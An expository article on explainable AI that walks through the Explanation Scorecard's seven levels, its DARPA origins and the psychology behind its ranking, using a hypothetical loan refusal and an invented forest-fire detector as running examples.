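# Graded scales of explanation quality for explainable AI

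## What an explanation of an AI system can contain

Explainable AI (XAI) is the area of AI research that tries to help people understand why an AI system produced a given output and how the system works in general. The need comes mostly from machine learning, in which a program learns to make decisions from many past cases instead of following a programmer's instructions. The resulting system can be accurate and still be a mass of numbers that nobody, including its builders, can read as a chain of reasons. Researchers have built many tools that add an explanation to the output, and these explanations vary widely in content. For example, one only lists the inputs that the system used, while another lets the user change the inputs and see how the output changes.

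Some researchers rank such explanations on graded scales. The best developed is the Explanation Scorecard, which has a null level and seven levels above it. Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein, Shane Mueller and colleagues published its current form in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023).

### One refused loan

Consumer lending is a common test case in this field. For a competition in explainable machine learning, the credit-scoring company FICO released records of around 10,000 applicants for home equity lines of credit, which are loans secured on the borrower's house. The records show whether each applicant later fell 90 days or more behind on payments. Researchers at IBM won the competition with two short rules for predicting who would repay, and *TED* (Hind, Wei and colleagues, 2018) prints both. In the example here, a hypothetical lender uses the first rule as its entire model,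 approving everyone who meets all three conditions and refusing everyone else. The last column gives the figures for an invented applicant.

| Feature | What it measures | The rule requires | The applicant has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory trades | Number of credit agreements in good standing | 23 or more | 25 |
| External risk estimate | A risk score from outside the lender; higher is safer | 70 or more | 72 |
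| Net fraction revolving burden | Revolving debt, such as card debt, as a percentage of the credit limit | 63 or less | 68 |

The applicant meets the first two conditions, misses the third by five points, and gets a refusal. The second IBM rule would not have helped, since it covers only people with 22 trades or fewer. Both rules predict repayment, and no real lender's approvals went into them. ("Trade" is the industry's word for a credit agreement, as *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) explains.)

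Each of the three inputs is a feature, which is anything measurable that goes into a model, such as a figure on a loan form, a word in an email, or a patch of pixels in a photograph. The least the lender could disclose is the list of features, and the applicant could do very little with it.

A heat map goes slightly further. It colours the parts of an input according to how much they mattered to the output, and researchers use it mostly for images. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) describes one way to make a heat map, which is to erase each region of the image in turn and see how far the decision changes. The same method works on the loan form. Replacing the applicant's 25 trades with a better number, or the risk score with a better one, does not change the refusal, because the burden still blocks the loan. Replacing the burden of 68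 with 50 changes the refusal to an approval, so the map colours only the burden. The map shows the applicant that the burden mattered, but not that the cutoff is 63, or even whether 68 was too high or too low. The map also depends on the replacement value, and would be blank if the burden were replaced with 75 instead of 50.

The heat map lacks the decision rule, a statement of how the system gets from inputs to a decision. This lender is an easy example because its rule and its model are the same thing. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, call such models self-interpretable. They contrast them with post-hoc explanations, which often come from separate software that describes a model from the outside. Most models of interest need post-hoc explanations. *Explanation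 Navigator* (2026) uses the same credit data, but its model is a three-layer neural network that takes in six of the 23 available features. That network cannot be written as one line of conditions, so a short rule could at best approximate it.

Researchers also sort explanations by scope. A local explanation covers one decision ("refused, because 68 is above 63"), while a global explanation covers how the system works in general, as the full three-part rule does. In practice, the two often overlap. Hoffman, Miller and colleagues, in *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* (2023), draw on a large collection of cases in which one person explained a complex system to another. Many of the global explanations contained particular instances, and many of the local ones contained generalisations. In the loan example, the local explanation also reveals a threshold that applies to every applicant.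 An applicant could easily conclude from it that anyone with a burden under 63 gets the loan, which is false, because two other conditions apply. *Explanation Navigator* is a study of how people read more into an explanation than it offers.

A counterfactual is a changed input that would have changed the decision. Phillips and colleagues cite a definition that requires the smallest such change. For the applicant, that is a burden of 63 with everything else unchanged. If the applicant owes $6,800 on cards with a combined limit of $10,000, paying off $500 is enough. A counterfactual need not reveal how the model works. This one gives the applicant a target without showing that the model also uses trades and risk scores.

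A semi-factual is a changed input that would have left the decision the same. The applicant would still have been refused with forty trades, a risk estimate of 90, or a burden of 64. Knowing this could keep the applicant from working for a year to improve the wrong number.

Unlike these items, which a lender can write down, a mental model is in the applicant's head. In XAI the term means the user's own picture of how the system works and when it fails, and *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) adds that the picture also includes the user's task, goals and situation. Such pictures are rarely complete, and people tend to overrate them. Suppose the applicant learns only that "card debt" counted, decides that the lender dislikes people with many cards, and closes an unused card with a $2,000 limit. The debt is still $6,800, but the limit has dropped to $8,000, so the burden has risen from 68 to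 85. The lender's explanation was true, but the applicant filled a gap in it with a guess that made things worse.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Someone who calls an explanation good may be judging what kind of information it offers, whether it helps the person who receives it, or whether it is faithful, meaning that it states what actually produced the output. Phillips and colleagues give each of these its own principle. The first, "explanation", requires only that a system supply some evidence or reasoning for its output, whether or not that reasoning is correct or intelligible. The second requires that the intended audience understand the explanation, and the third that it be true to the system's actual process.

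An explanation that gives part of a decision rule can still be unclear or false, as two imaginary letters from the lender show. The first reads "NetFractionRevolvingBurden exceeds 63". It is faithful, but most applicants would not understand it. The second reads "We require a risk estimate of at least 75, and yours is 72". It offers the same kind of information in plain words, but it is false. An applicant who trusted it would work on the risk score, come back with 76, and be refused again.

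Whether an explanation helps also depends on the reader. Hind and colleagues separate four audiences: people who use the system's advice to make decisions, such as loan officers; people affected by those decisions; regulators; and the engineers who build the system. The first letter would suit a loan officer well. Even for one reader, "helps" can mean several things. *Measures for explainable AI* distinguishes the goodness of an explanation, which independent researchers can judge from the explanation alone, from satisfaction, which users report after working with the system. It warns that a person can feel satisfied while their understanding is patchy or wrong. Similarly, Mueller and colleagues say that extra explanatory material may raise trust in a system without improving understanding. Higher user satisfaction in a study is therefore not enough to show that users understand the system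 better.

Faithfulness is the hardest of the three for an outsider to judge, and people often confuse it with two other qualities. One is the correctness of the decision. The two IBM rules together predict repayment correctly in only 72% of cases. A lender that used both rules and quoted them truthfully would still give a faithful explanation every time, even when it misjudged the borrower.

The other is plausibility. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* reports a different set of rules from the same data, based on late payments, the age of accounts and recent credit inquiries as well as debt. These rules predict who repays with 71% accuracy, about as well as the first set, so a sensible and accurate rule may still not be the one a particular model follows.

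The method that Hind and colleagues propose in *TED* makes this gap concrete, because it aims at the second question and leaves the third aside. They took the credit data, changed the recorded outcome wherever it disagreed with the two rules, and gave every case one of eight ready-made explanations, two for good payers and six for bad ones. Then they trained a random forest, a model in which 100 decision trees vote, to produce the decision and the explanation together. The forest gave the assigned explanation 99.4% of the time, and accuracy on the decision itself rose from 99.2% to 99.6%. (They concede that the figures may be artificially high, given how they made the data.)

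The hypothetical applicant would very probably be told that their revolving burden is above the limit, which is clear and useful. But the forest learned to give explanations the same way it learned to make decisions, by imitating labelled cases, and its training doesn't require an explanation to describe how the trees voted. Hind and colleagues acknowledge this. They set out to reproduce the reasoning of a human expert in the field, and they recommend other methods to engineers who want to look inside the model. Checking whether an explanation matches the model's inner workings requires testing the model itself.

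A graded scale answers only the first question. It ranks explanations by the kind of information they offer, from features up to tools for exploration, so an explanation's rank doesn't answer the other two questions. For example, the false letter about the risk estimate would rank as high as a true one in the same form.

The Explanation Scorecard is an ordinal scale, so it ranks its levels without fixing the distances between them. Level 6 is above Level 3, but not twice as high.

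A Scorecard level records the kind of information a system presents, because raters assign it by looking at what the system presents, without involving users. But *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* describes the levels as ranking how deeply an explanation supports sensemaking, the user's active effort to build and correct a mental model. It is a hypothesis that explanations at higher levels help users understand better. According to the same article, the order does not run simply from "weaker to better". Mueller and colleagues expected higher levels of the earlier Scorecard to offer more relevant information in general, but did not claim that a higher-level explanation would be better than a lower-level one in a particular case.

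### The programme behind the Scorecard

The Scorecard came out of the Explainable AI programme at DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for advanced research. DARPA drew up the programme in 2015, and the research ran from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). The programme was meant to help end users, such as an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to act on a system's recommendation, or an operator who sends out an autonomous vehicle and needs to know when it will fail.

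DARPA chose eleven teams to build explainable systems and a twelfth, led from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, to work on the psychology of explanation. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the eleven teams' projects, which varied widely. A team at Raytheon BBN wanted its system to justify answers about pictures in words, for example by saying that an object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars. Rutgers researchers selected the training examples that would best teach a user how the model behaves. The Texas A&M team used heat maps and topic clusters to explain results for news and social media. The Palo Alto Research Center's system drew a map of a simulated drone's flight and divided it into segments that it could explain. A group led from the University of Texas at Dallas let users correct the underlying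 model.

The test problems varied as much as the explanations did. In the first phase, each team chose its own problem in one of two areas, data analysis or autonomous systems, and the choices ranged from pedestrian detection to the strategy game StarCraft II and videos of people cooking. The teams shared a framework for measuring effects on users, with categories for satisfaction, mental models, task performance and appropriate trust. They were to test their systems with full explanations, partial explanations and none, and to compare the results with those of a conventional system that explained nothing. These comparisons can show whether a team's explanations helped its own users with its own task, but they don't directly show how a heat map over news stories and an annotated drone flight differ as explanations.

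A common vocabulary for the contents of an explanation would at least allow that comparison. The psychology team developed one in discussions with the system developers early in the programme, and applied the first version to the approaches then in use. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* reports that the developers generally found the vocabulary interesting because it let them think about how to extend what their systems could explain. The team claimed only that it might help in "comparing and contrasting the various approaches" (Klein, Hoffman and Mueller, 2021, *Scorecard for Self-Explaining Capabilities of AI Systems*).

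## The seven levels of the Explanation Scorecard

*Evaluating machine-generated explanations* gives each numbered level of the Scorecard a caption in everyday words, such as "Here's what it looked at" for Level 1. The table below rephrases the captions as questions a user might ask.

| Level | Name | The user's question | Common forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null | No explanation | None answered | A bare decision |
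| 1 | Surface features | What did it look at? | Heat maps, boxes drawn around objects, highlighted words, features listed with their weights |
| 2 | Instances of success | What does it get right? | Typical examples of a category, demonstrations, correct past decisions |
| 3 | Instances of failure | What does it get wrong? | Wrong past decisions, often next to correct ones |
| 4 | AI reasoning | How does it decide? | Rules, decision trees, diagrams of how the system parsed a sentence, lists of the goals most active when it chose |
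| 5 | Diagnosis of failures | Why did it get that wrong? | Statements of the rule or limit behind a mistake |
| 6 | Exploration | What would change its decision, and what would not? | Counterfactuals, semi-factuals, tools for editing an input |
| 7 | Interactive adaptation | How can the system improve, and how can I? | Dialogue, corrections and annotations that change later explanations |

The hypothetical lender could explain the same refusal at every one of these levels. It approves applicants who have at least 23 satisfactory trades, a risk estimate of at least 70 and a revolving burden of at most 63. The refused applicant has 25 satisfactory trades, a risk estimate of 72 and a revolving burden of 68.

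### Features and examples

At the null level, the applicant gets a one-line refusal and can only guess at the reason. It could be card debt, age, address, or a missing signature.

A Level 1 letter names the three features, or includes the heat map described earlier, in which only the burden is coloured. The applicant can stop worrying about age and address and concentrate on card debt. The letter does not give the cutoff or the other two conditions. Mueller and colleagues say that surface features alone do little to show how a system works, but become useful alongside examples of its successes and failures.

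Level 2 adds cases that the system got right. This is difficult for a lender, which never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, but it can run its rule on old records of people who did get a loan. Suppose it picks three past borrowers (all invented here) and sends the applicant the first two.

| Past borrower | Trades | Risk estimate | Burden | What the rule gives | What happened |
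|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 81 | 20 | Approval | Repaid |
| B | 24 | 71 | 77 | Refusal | Fell 90 days behind |
| C | 31 | 85 | 66 | Refusal | Repaid |

Borrowers A and B are successes. The applicant's figures look much more like B's than A's, which begins to explain the refusal. But B is worse than A on every feature, so the two cases fit at least three theories: too few trades, too low a risk estimate, or too much card debt. An applicant with an estimate of 72 could easily settle on the wrong one. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* notes that users at Level 1 or 2 may form several hypotheses about the system's rule. The lender's choice of cases also matters a lot, and Mueller and colleagues warn that examples chosen at random may not help at all.

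The success must also be the system's own. If the letter reported that 60% of borrowers with similar debts had repaid, raters would not count that as an instance of success, because it is a fact about borrowers.

Borrower C brings the explanation to Level 3, because the rule refuses C, who in fact repaid. C has more trades than A and a better risk estimate, so of the three features only the burden can explain the refusal, and the applicant can now discard two of the three theories. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* separates failures from successes mainly because failures help users disconfirm their hypotheses. That argument is weaker here than it looks, because a borrower with C's figures who had defaulted would have ruled out the same two theories, and refusing that borrower would have counted as a success.

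However, only a failure can show the applicant that the system makes mistakes and that a burden of 66 does not prove someone is a bad borrower. According to the same article, features and successes may encourage unearned trust, which failures can correct. A lender would have many failures to choose from, since the two IBM rules misjudge 28% of cases. The definition of Level 3 also includes cases in which the machine had low confidence, even if nobody has established that the system got them wrong.

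After all three cases, the applicant still doesn't know the cutoff. The rule accepted a burden of 20 and rejected one of 66, so the cutoff could be anywhere in between.

### Rules and diagnoses

At Level 4 the applicant gets the decision rule itself. The applicant can check its three conditions in a few seconds and see that the burden is five points too high. The applicant can also apply the rule to other people, which was not possible with the heat map.

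A decision rule may still leave out much of the model. The second IBM rule that Hind and colleagues print accepts people with at most 22 trades, a risk estimate of at least 76 and a burden of at most 78. Suppose a lender used both rules but quoted only the first in its letters. If the applicant's sister had 20 trades, an estimate of 80 and a burden of 70, she would read the letter and decide not to apply, although the lender would have approved her.

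That letter would still be at Level 4. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* uses this rule, without the other rule, as an example of the level. The article also gives the last condition as "below 63" where Hind and colleagues have "63 or less", so a reader with a burden of exactly 63 would expect the wrong decision. Neither the omission nor the error affects the level.

The rule also doesn't show when it goes wrong. Suppose the refusal was a mistake. Another lender gave the applicant the loan, and the applicant made every payment on time for two years. The first lender investigates and finds that the applicant normally owes about $5,000 on cards with a combined limit of $10,000, which is a burden of 50. In the month of the application, the applicant bought a new boiler for $1,800, and the balance rose to $6,800. The rule uses the balance from a single month, so one purchase counted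 as a lasting debt.

A letter that explains this is at Level 5. It lets the applicant anticipate other failures, because anyone who makes a large purchase just before applying runs the same risk and can avoid it by paying off the purchase first. But the diagnosis covers only one kind of mistake. Borrower C may have had a burden of 66 for years, and other people pass all three conditions and then default. A diagnosis can also be wrong, but the lender could check this one by rerunning the rule with the previous month's balance.

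Raters can easily mistake a display of failures for a diagnosis of them. "The rule refused borrower C, who repaid" belongs at Level 3, and would stay there even if the lender added fifty similar cases and highlighted the burden in each. The applicant would know that the rule sometimes refuses good borrowers but not what sets those borrowers apart, whereas the letter about the boiler gives a reason that applies to new cases. Similarly, *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* discusses a photo classifier that shows two heat maps, one for each of two possible categories, such as a bird and a person. The raters placed it at Level 3 because the maps show what the system confused but not why.

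### Exploration and adaptation

At Level 6 the applicant can test how changes to the input affect the decision. For example, a web page might have three sliders, set to the applicant's 25 trades, risk estimate of 72 and burden of 68. If lowering the burden to 62 gets the application approved, that change is a counterfactual. If the burden is back at 68 and the application is still refused after raising trades to 40, that change is a semi-factual. For photographs, the equivalent tools blur part of the picture, delete a region, or fill it in with something else.

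An applicant could work out the whole rule this way in ten trials. A burden of 63 gives approval and 64 gives refusal, which fixes that cutoff. With the burden at 62, the applicant can lower the number of trades one at a time until refusal comes at 22, then restore the trades and lower the risk estimate the same way until refusal comes at 69.

However, this method can miss a rule that requires two changes at once. If the lender used both IBM rules, the same ten trials would give the same ten results, and the applicant would never discover the second rule. To find it, the applicant would have to lower the number of trades to 22 or fewer and raise the risk estimate to 76 or more in the same trial. Testing every combination is rarely practical, because three sliders with 100 positions each allow a million combinations, and six allow a trillion.

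The sliders also can't show that the refusal was a mistake, because they show what the rule would do with other figures, not who would repay. The earlier Scorecard treated manipulation by the user as one way of diagnosing failures. A simplified three-step version of the scale, on ShadowBox Training's web page *Artificial Intelligence*, also combines the two in its top level, though ShadowBox says there that it has no real-world examples of that level. The 2023 version separates manipulation from diagnosis, which fits the loan case, where the lender needed the applicant's later payments and earlier balances to find the mistake and its cause.

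A system can reach Level 6 without letting the user do anything, because the definition accepts contrasts from the machine as well as from the user. A letter with the single sentence "With a burden of 63, we would have approved you" therefore qualifies, and the raters gave Level 6 to a loan system that produced such sentences. This letter ranks above one with the full three-part rule, though it gives much less information about how the lender decides.

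Level 7 requires both the system and the user to adapt. Suppose the applicant types into the lender's web page that the balance includes the cost of a boiler, and that they don't understand the phrase "net fraction revolving burden". The system then switches to the average balance over three months. The applicant owed $5,000, $5,000 and $6,800, so the average is $5,600, the burden is 56, and the loan is approved. From now on, the explanations also give the debt and the credit limit in dollars.

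The applicant then answers a question on the page about whether closing the unused card with the $2,000 limit would help. The applicant still thinks it would, but the page shows that closing the card would raise the burden to 70 and bring back the refusal, which improves the applicant's mental model too.

*Evaluating machine-generated explanations* says that at Level 7 there is no longer a distinction between an explanatory system and an intelligent tutor, a program that adapts its teaching to a student. A good intelligent tutor needs models of the subject, the task, the AI system and the user's understanding of the task. The lender's page needed something similar to choose a question that would expose the applicant's mistake about unused cards.

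Either side could learn the wrong lesson. An applicant with a serious debt problem could also blame a boiler, and the system might accept the excuse. Under the definition, the explanations that improve can be at any lower level, so a system that shows only heat maps could reach Level 7 if users' criticism led it to produce better ones.

Many systems accept feedback without reaching Level 7. If the lender had switched to the three-month average but kept sending the same letter, the applicant's complaint would have improved the lender's decisions but not its explanations. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* makes the same distinction for a self-driving system that learned from human advice. Users could correct the reasoning behind the driving but not the explanations, so the raters kept the system at Level 4.

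The test for Level 7 is less clear than this case suggests, because the definition first allows feedback that improves either the AI model or the explanations, and then asks for improvements to both. The raters also gave Level 7 to an image-retrieval system whose users mark which retrieved pictures are right, though this seems to be feedback to the AI alone.

### From the parts to a score

An explanation often has several parts at different levels, and the system receives the highest level that any part reaches. If the lender's letter contains a heat map, two past successes and the decision rule, it scores Level 4.

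A combination of features can score higher than any of them would alone. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* assigns Level 5 to an explanation that combines a decision rule with failed cases that violate it, although the failed cases alone would be Level 3 and the rule alone Level 4. A user who sees both can tell which condition a case broke, which comes close to a reason for the failure.

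An explanation can also score at one level without having the features of the levels below it. The web page with three sliders scores Level 6 even if it shows no past cases and states no rule. The raters at first assumed that each level included everything below it. They dropped this assumption during the scoring, which settled most of their remaining disagreements.

An invented system that checks camera images for forest fires and alerts a ranger illustrates both rules. Its explanations have four parts, and it also accepts feedback.

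| What the ranger gets | Level on its own | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A heat map of the image that set off the alert | 1 | It shows where the system looked |
| Six past alerts that turned out to be fires | 2 | The system was right each time |
| Six false alarms | 3 | The system was wrong, and the pictures give no reason |
| A note under one false alarm: mist in low sunlight has the same colour and soft edges as the smoke in the training images | 5 | It gives the cause of a mistake |
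| A button for reporting false alarms, which the developers use to retrain the detector | None | It changes the detector but not the explanations |

A rater who goes down the table starts at Level 1. The two sets of past alerts raise the score to Level 2 and then Level 3, and the note about mist raises it to Level 5. Level 4 is missing because no part of the system states a general rule for telling smoke from other things, but the system can still score Level 5 because a level need not include those below it. The button doesn't change the score, which stays at Level 5.

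The developers could also use the scale to plan improvements. If they add a brush that lets the ranger erase part of an image and run the detector again, the system moves up to Level 6. The ranger might erase a bank of mist, see the alert disappear, and learn that the mist had caused it. To reach Level 7, the developers would have to use the ranger's reports to improve the explanations too, for example by adding a note about each new kind of false alarm. They would also need to give the ranger a way to discover and correct misunderstandings about the detector.

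Now suppose the developers keep the brush but remove the past alerts and the note about mist. The system still scores Level 6, even though the ranger has lost every example of a false alarm and the only diagnosis. Anyone comparing two systems therefore needs a list of the levels each one covers, as well as its highest level.

### What the scale leaves out

By design, the Scorecard leaves out several differences between explanations, including format. The lender's rule is at Level 4 whether the applicant reads it as a sentence, a diagram or three lines of program code. The raters gave Level 4 both to snippets of code about hospital readmissions and to plain-English commentary on a program's moves in the video game Frogger.

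The scale also does not distinguish local from global explanations, so "refused, because 68 is above 63" and the full three-part rule are both at Level 4. The earlier Scorecard had a separate level for general descriptions of a system's mechanism, such as "a neural network trained on past loans", but the 2023 version does not. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* treats such descriptions as something users should get anyway, in their initial instructions and training.

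The level doesn't depend on the type of user either. A technical report by the lender's engineers on how the date of the balance distorts the burden would be at Level 5, like the letter about the boiler, although most applicants could use only the letter. According to the article, any level can suit any group of users, but the form and content may have to differ between groups.

The levels don't measure how hard an explanation is to understand. The letter about the boiler takes a minute to understand, while a Level 1 table with the weights of a hundred features could take an afternoon. The scale also groups methods that computer scientists keep separate. Level 1 includes heat maps as well as sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a slight change in an input changes the output, and activation maximisation, which looks for the input that most strongly activates some part of a neural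 network.

The scorecard also leaves out where an explanation comes from. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) makes this one of its three dimensions for sorting explanations, alongside depth and scope. The dimension is a continuum from introspective explanations, which give the system's actual reasons, to rationalisations produced after the fact. According to the paper, it is vital to know which kind an explanation is when using it to correct faults, predict how a critical system will behave, or hold someone accountable.

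The Scorecard does not record whether an explanation gives the system's actual rule or an approximation of it. If the lender replaced its rule with a neural network and kept quoting the three conditions as an approximation, its letters would stay at Level 4.

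## The case for ranking explanations in this order

Seven definitions can sort explanations into kinds, but ranking the kinds requires reasons to think that, for example, a decision rule helps a user more than a display of past mistakes does. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* draws its reasons from the psychology of memory and learning.

### The psychology behind the scale

In the 1970s, psychologists studying how people learn words developed the idea of depth of processing, which the article traces to a 1972 paper by Craik and Lockhart. Someone can check whether the word "boiler" is in capital letters just by looking at it, but has to think about what the word means to decide whether a boiler would fit in a kitchen cupboard. Many studies found that people remember words better after thinking about their meaning.

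The Scorecard applies this contrast to explanations, with surface features at the bottom and richer material higher up. The memory research supports a low end and a high end, but it gives no order for the levels between them, such as failures, rules and diagnoses. The analogy is also loose because the word studies varied what people did with the same words, while the Scorecard ranks the material itself, and a user can skim a complete decision rule as carelessly as a heat map.

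The other foundation is the self-explanation effect, in which learners understand material better when they explain it to themselves. Mueller and colleagues cite research by Chi and colleagues (1989) on how students learn to solve problems from worked examples. Students who ask why a step follows have to connect it with what they already know, and may notice a conflict. Explaining also draws attention away from incidental details and toward the structure of a problem, which carries over to new problems.

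An early model in the DARPA programme left out the work users do to understand a system. In that model, the system generates an explanation, the user receives and understands it, and performance improves. The psychologists later called this "spoon feeding". *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* (2023) describes their alternative, a loop in which users explain the system to themselves, work with it, see how well that goes, and refine their mental model. An explanation is useful if it gives them material for this process. According to *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, explanations at higher levels require users to make somewhat more sophisticated inferences, but also give them more support in making them.

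The self-explanation effect less clearly favours this order. *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* warns that explanations can impair learning if they don't encourage the learner to discover patterns. An applicant who gets the three-part rule has much less to discover than one who has to work out why the rule refuses C by comparing borrowers A, B and C. On this theory alone, one could defend ranking cases above rules.

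The argument for the rule is that it makes other kinds of thinking possible. According to *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, decision rules let users consider when and why a decision was correct. An applicant who knows that the lender tests the burden in a single month can ask whether one month reveals much about a borrower. But an applicant can also check the three conditions and put the letter away without doing any of that thinking.

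How hard users think also depends on things outside the explanation. *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* describes an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina (2022) on judgements about nutrition. Participants who saw the AI's explanation without its recommendation made better decisions and learned more than those who saw the recommendation, with or without an explanation. The conclusion was that people engage more when the system withholds its decision. Hiding a recommendation does not change the explanation's Scorecard level, so two systems at the same level can differ in how much self-explanation they prompt.

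Research on intelligent tutors supports combining levels more than ranking them. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* concludes from this research that a good tutor helps learners compare cases, build scattered facts into general structures, and reflect on experience. Past mistakes, rules and sliders can all contribute to that. Mueller and colleagues suggest that heat maps for several related examples may work better than heat maps or examples alone. They also argue that no statement, picture or example is an explanation in itself, because explaining is a process in which two parties reach common ground. A Scorecard rating can't cover that process, since the raters see only what the system presents.

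### Why failures rank above successes

*Evaluating machine-generated explanations* ranks failures above successes because failures can disconfirm a user's hypotheses. In the loan example, a correct refusal could have done that too, so the argument doesn't hold in every case.

A case refutes the user's hypothesis about the system, *h*, when the system's output differs from what *h* predicts. If *h* predicts the correct answer, only a failure can refute it, because any other output is wrong. If *h* predicts a wrong answer, a success can refute it, and when there are only two possible outputs, such as approval and refusal, only a success can.

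Failures are therefore most informative for users whose hypotheses usually predict the right answer. Users typically have such hypotheses about tasks that people do easily. *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* mentions an AI system that confused a turtle with a rifle. A user may suppose that such a system recognises turtles by their shells and legs, as people do. Because this hypothesis predicts the right answer for almost every photograph, the user will have reason to doubt it only after seeing a failure, such as a turtle labelled as a rifle.

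The loan example is different because nobody can tell from an application form who will repay. The theory that the lender cares only about the number of trades makes many wrong predictions about borrowers, so the lender's correct decisions can refute it too. The case for putting Level 3 above Level 2 is therefore strong for recognising objects but much weaker for forecasts.

The usefulness of showing failures also depends on what the user has seen before. *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* says that contrasts may help only users who already have a mental model of the system's typical behaviour. Without one, examples of failure may just frustrate users and make them distrust the system. The article adds that reliance can collapse when an AI fails in a way that no human would, and failures of this kind are the most informative about the turtle classifier. This is a good argument for showing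 successes before failures, but a system that shows only failures still gets Level 3.

### How the order changed

The Scorecard's order has changed. Mueller and colleagues print an earlier version with eight ranks, including the null level as the first. The table shows it alongside the 2023 version.

| Kind of information | Rank in the earlier Scorecard | Level in the 2023 Scorecard |
|---|---|---|
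| No explanation | 1 | Null |
| Features | 2 | 1 |
| Successes | 3 | 2 |
| Mechanisms | 4 | None |
| AI reasoning | 5 | 4 |
| Failures | 6 | 3 |
| User feedback on explanations | Part of 6 | 7 |
| Comparisons, including counterfactuals | 7 | Mostly 6 |
| Diagnoses of failures | 8 | 5 |
| Manipulation by the user | Part of 8 | 6 |

Both versions of the scale give the same six kinds of information their own places above the null level, if Comparisons counts as the forerunner of Exploration. Of the 15 possible pairs among these six, 13 are in the same order in both versions. Failures swapped places with AI reasoning, and comparisons swapped places with diagnoses.

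The second exchange matters more than one would expect from the count, because it changed which explanations rank highest. The lender's letter about the boiler had the highest possible rank on the earlier Scorecard, but on the 2023 version it ranks below the single sentence "With a burden of 63, we would have approved you".

*Evaluating machine-generated explanations* comes close to giving a reason for the loss of Mechanisms when it advises covering them in users' initial instructions. But this advice doesn't show that describing the mechanism does little for users. Mueller and colleagues cite a thesis by Alam (2020) in which global explanations affected people's final judgements of their understanding.

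The 2023 article only partly justifies changing where failures rank. It explains why failures belong above successes, and its statement that decision rules go beyond "cues and hints, to reasons" would put rules above both. But it doesn't discuss the earlier order or respond to Mueller and colleagues' argument for it, which was that failures are often very informative because they show a system's limits as well as how it works.

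The forest-fire detector shows that either order can be right. Suppose one ranger knows that the detector sends an alert for any grey shape with soft edges. Another has never seen this rule but has looked at six false alarms, all caused by mist. The second ranger is better prepared for a misty morning, unless the first has thought of mist, but the first is better prepared when a lorry raises a cloud of dust.

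The 2023 article gives no reason for moving diagnosis down from the top. Mueller and colleagues had thought that explanations which help users diagnose failures might be the most powerful, because they reveal what makes the difference between success and failure. The 2023 article introduces Levels 6 and 7 as jumps in "machine capability", which concerns the machine more than the user. It is also not obvious that these levels require a more capable machine, since the lender's sliders need only the rule, while the letter about the boiler took an investigation.

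A likelier motive is the principle that explanation is an exploratory activity, one of twelve principles in *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users*. That article invokes the philosopher John Dewey's theory of inquiry and says that explanations should not force learners to adopt the AI's model. If that is right, a tool that lets users find the cause of a failure may serve them better than a statement of the cause. This is an inference, since neither article gives the principle as the reason for the new order.

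*Evaluating machine-generated explanations* attributes its refinements of the Scorecard to discussions with developers and to the raters' experience scoring systems. Scoring can show that raters confuse two levels, but not which of the two helps users more. The article's conclusion lists an open question for future experiments: whether explanations at higher levels help users develop richer mental models.

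The date of the original version is uncertain. Mueller and colleagues attribute the Scorecard to the technical report by Klein and colleagues, which they date to 2019. The 2023 article dates the report to 2020, and Michigan Technological University's record gives 2 November 2021. The scale is certainly older than that, because ShadowBox's *AIQ* (2021), a web page from February of that year, already lists a "Self-Explaining Scorecard" among the tools of a team led by Gary Klein. The November date probably marks a later posting of the report.

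### Objections to a single ranking

Education researchers have had a similar argument about ranking what people learn. The best-known scheme, Bloom's taxonomy, lists six mental processes: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. According to *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, Marzano and Kendall (2007) argued that nobody can unambiguously rank learning content or mental processes by how demanding they are, because people sometimes learn complex procedures easily. The article adds that even examination questions can be hard to rank consistently by difficulty. With explanations, for example, a loan officer might understand the lender's whole rule immediately, while an applicant struggles with its first condition.

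The article replies that the Scorecard doesn't rank explanations by difficulty, because its levels concern the manner in which explanations support sensemaking. This answers the objection as stated, but elsewhere the article defines the levels by the *extent* to which information supports sensemaking. Differences in extent put explanations in an order, which differences in manner alone do not, but extent can vary from one reader to another just as difficulty can.

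The scale also still reflects difficulty, since according to the article, users at higher levels are expected to make more sophisticated inferences. The objection is even stronger against the earlier Scorecard, because Mueller and colleagues said that its order generally follows the complexity of the reasoning an explanation supports.

However, they claimed only that a higher level is generally more effective, so a few counterexamples, such as a ranger who gains more from false alarms than from a rule, do not refute the claim. But it also gives little guidance to a developer who must choose between two explanations for one group of users.

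Another objection concerns Level 6. White and Garcez (2021) argued that counterfactuals lack explanatory value, and *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* gives the lack of a causal model as their reason. Three imaginary lenders illustrate the problem. Lender X uses the three-part rule. Lender Y considers only the burden and accepts any up to 63. Lender Z accepts any burden up to the number of trades plus 38. All three refuse the applicant, who has 25 trades, a risk estimate of 72 and a burden of 68, and all three can truthfully say that a burden of 63 would have changed the decision.

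| Input | Lender X | Lender Y | Lender Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden 63, nothing else changed | Approval | Approval | Approval |
| Burden 63, trades 24 | Approval | Approval | Refusal |
| Burden 63, risk estimate 69 | Refusal | Approval | Approval |

The applicant can't tell from the counterfactual which lender this is. If an applicant pays off some debt and closes one credit agreement, leaving 24 trades, they would get the loan from X or Y but not from Z.

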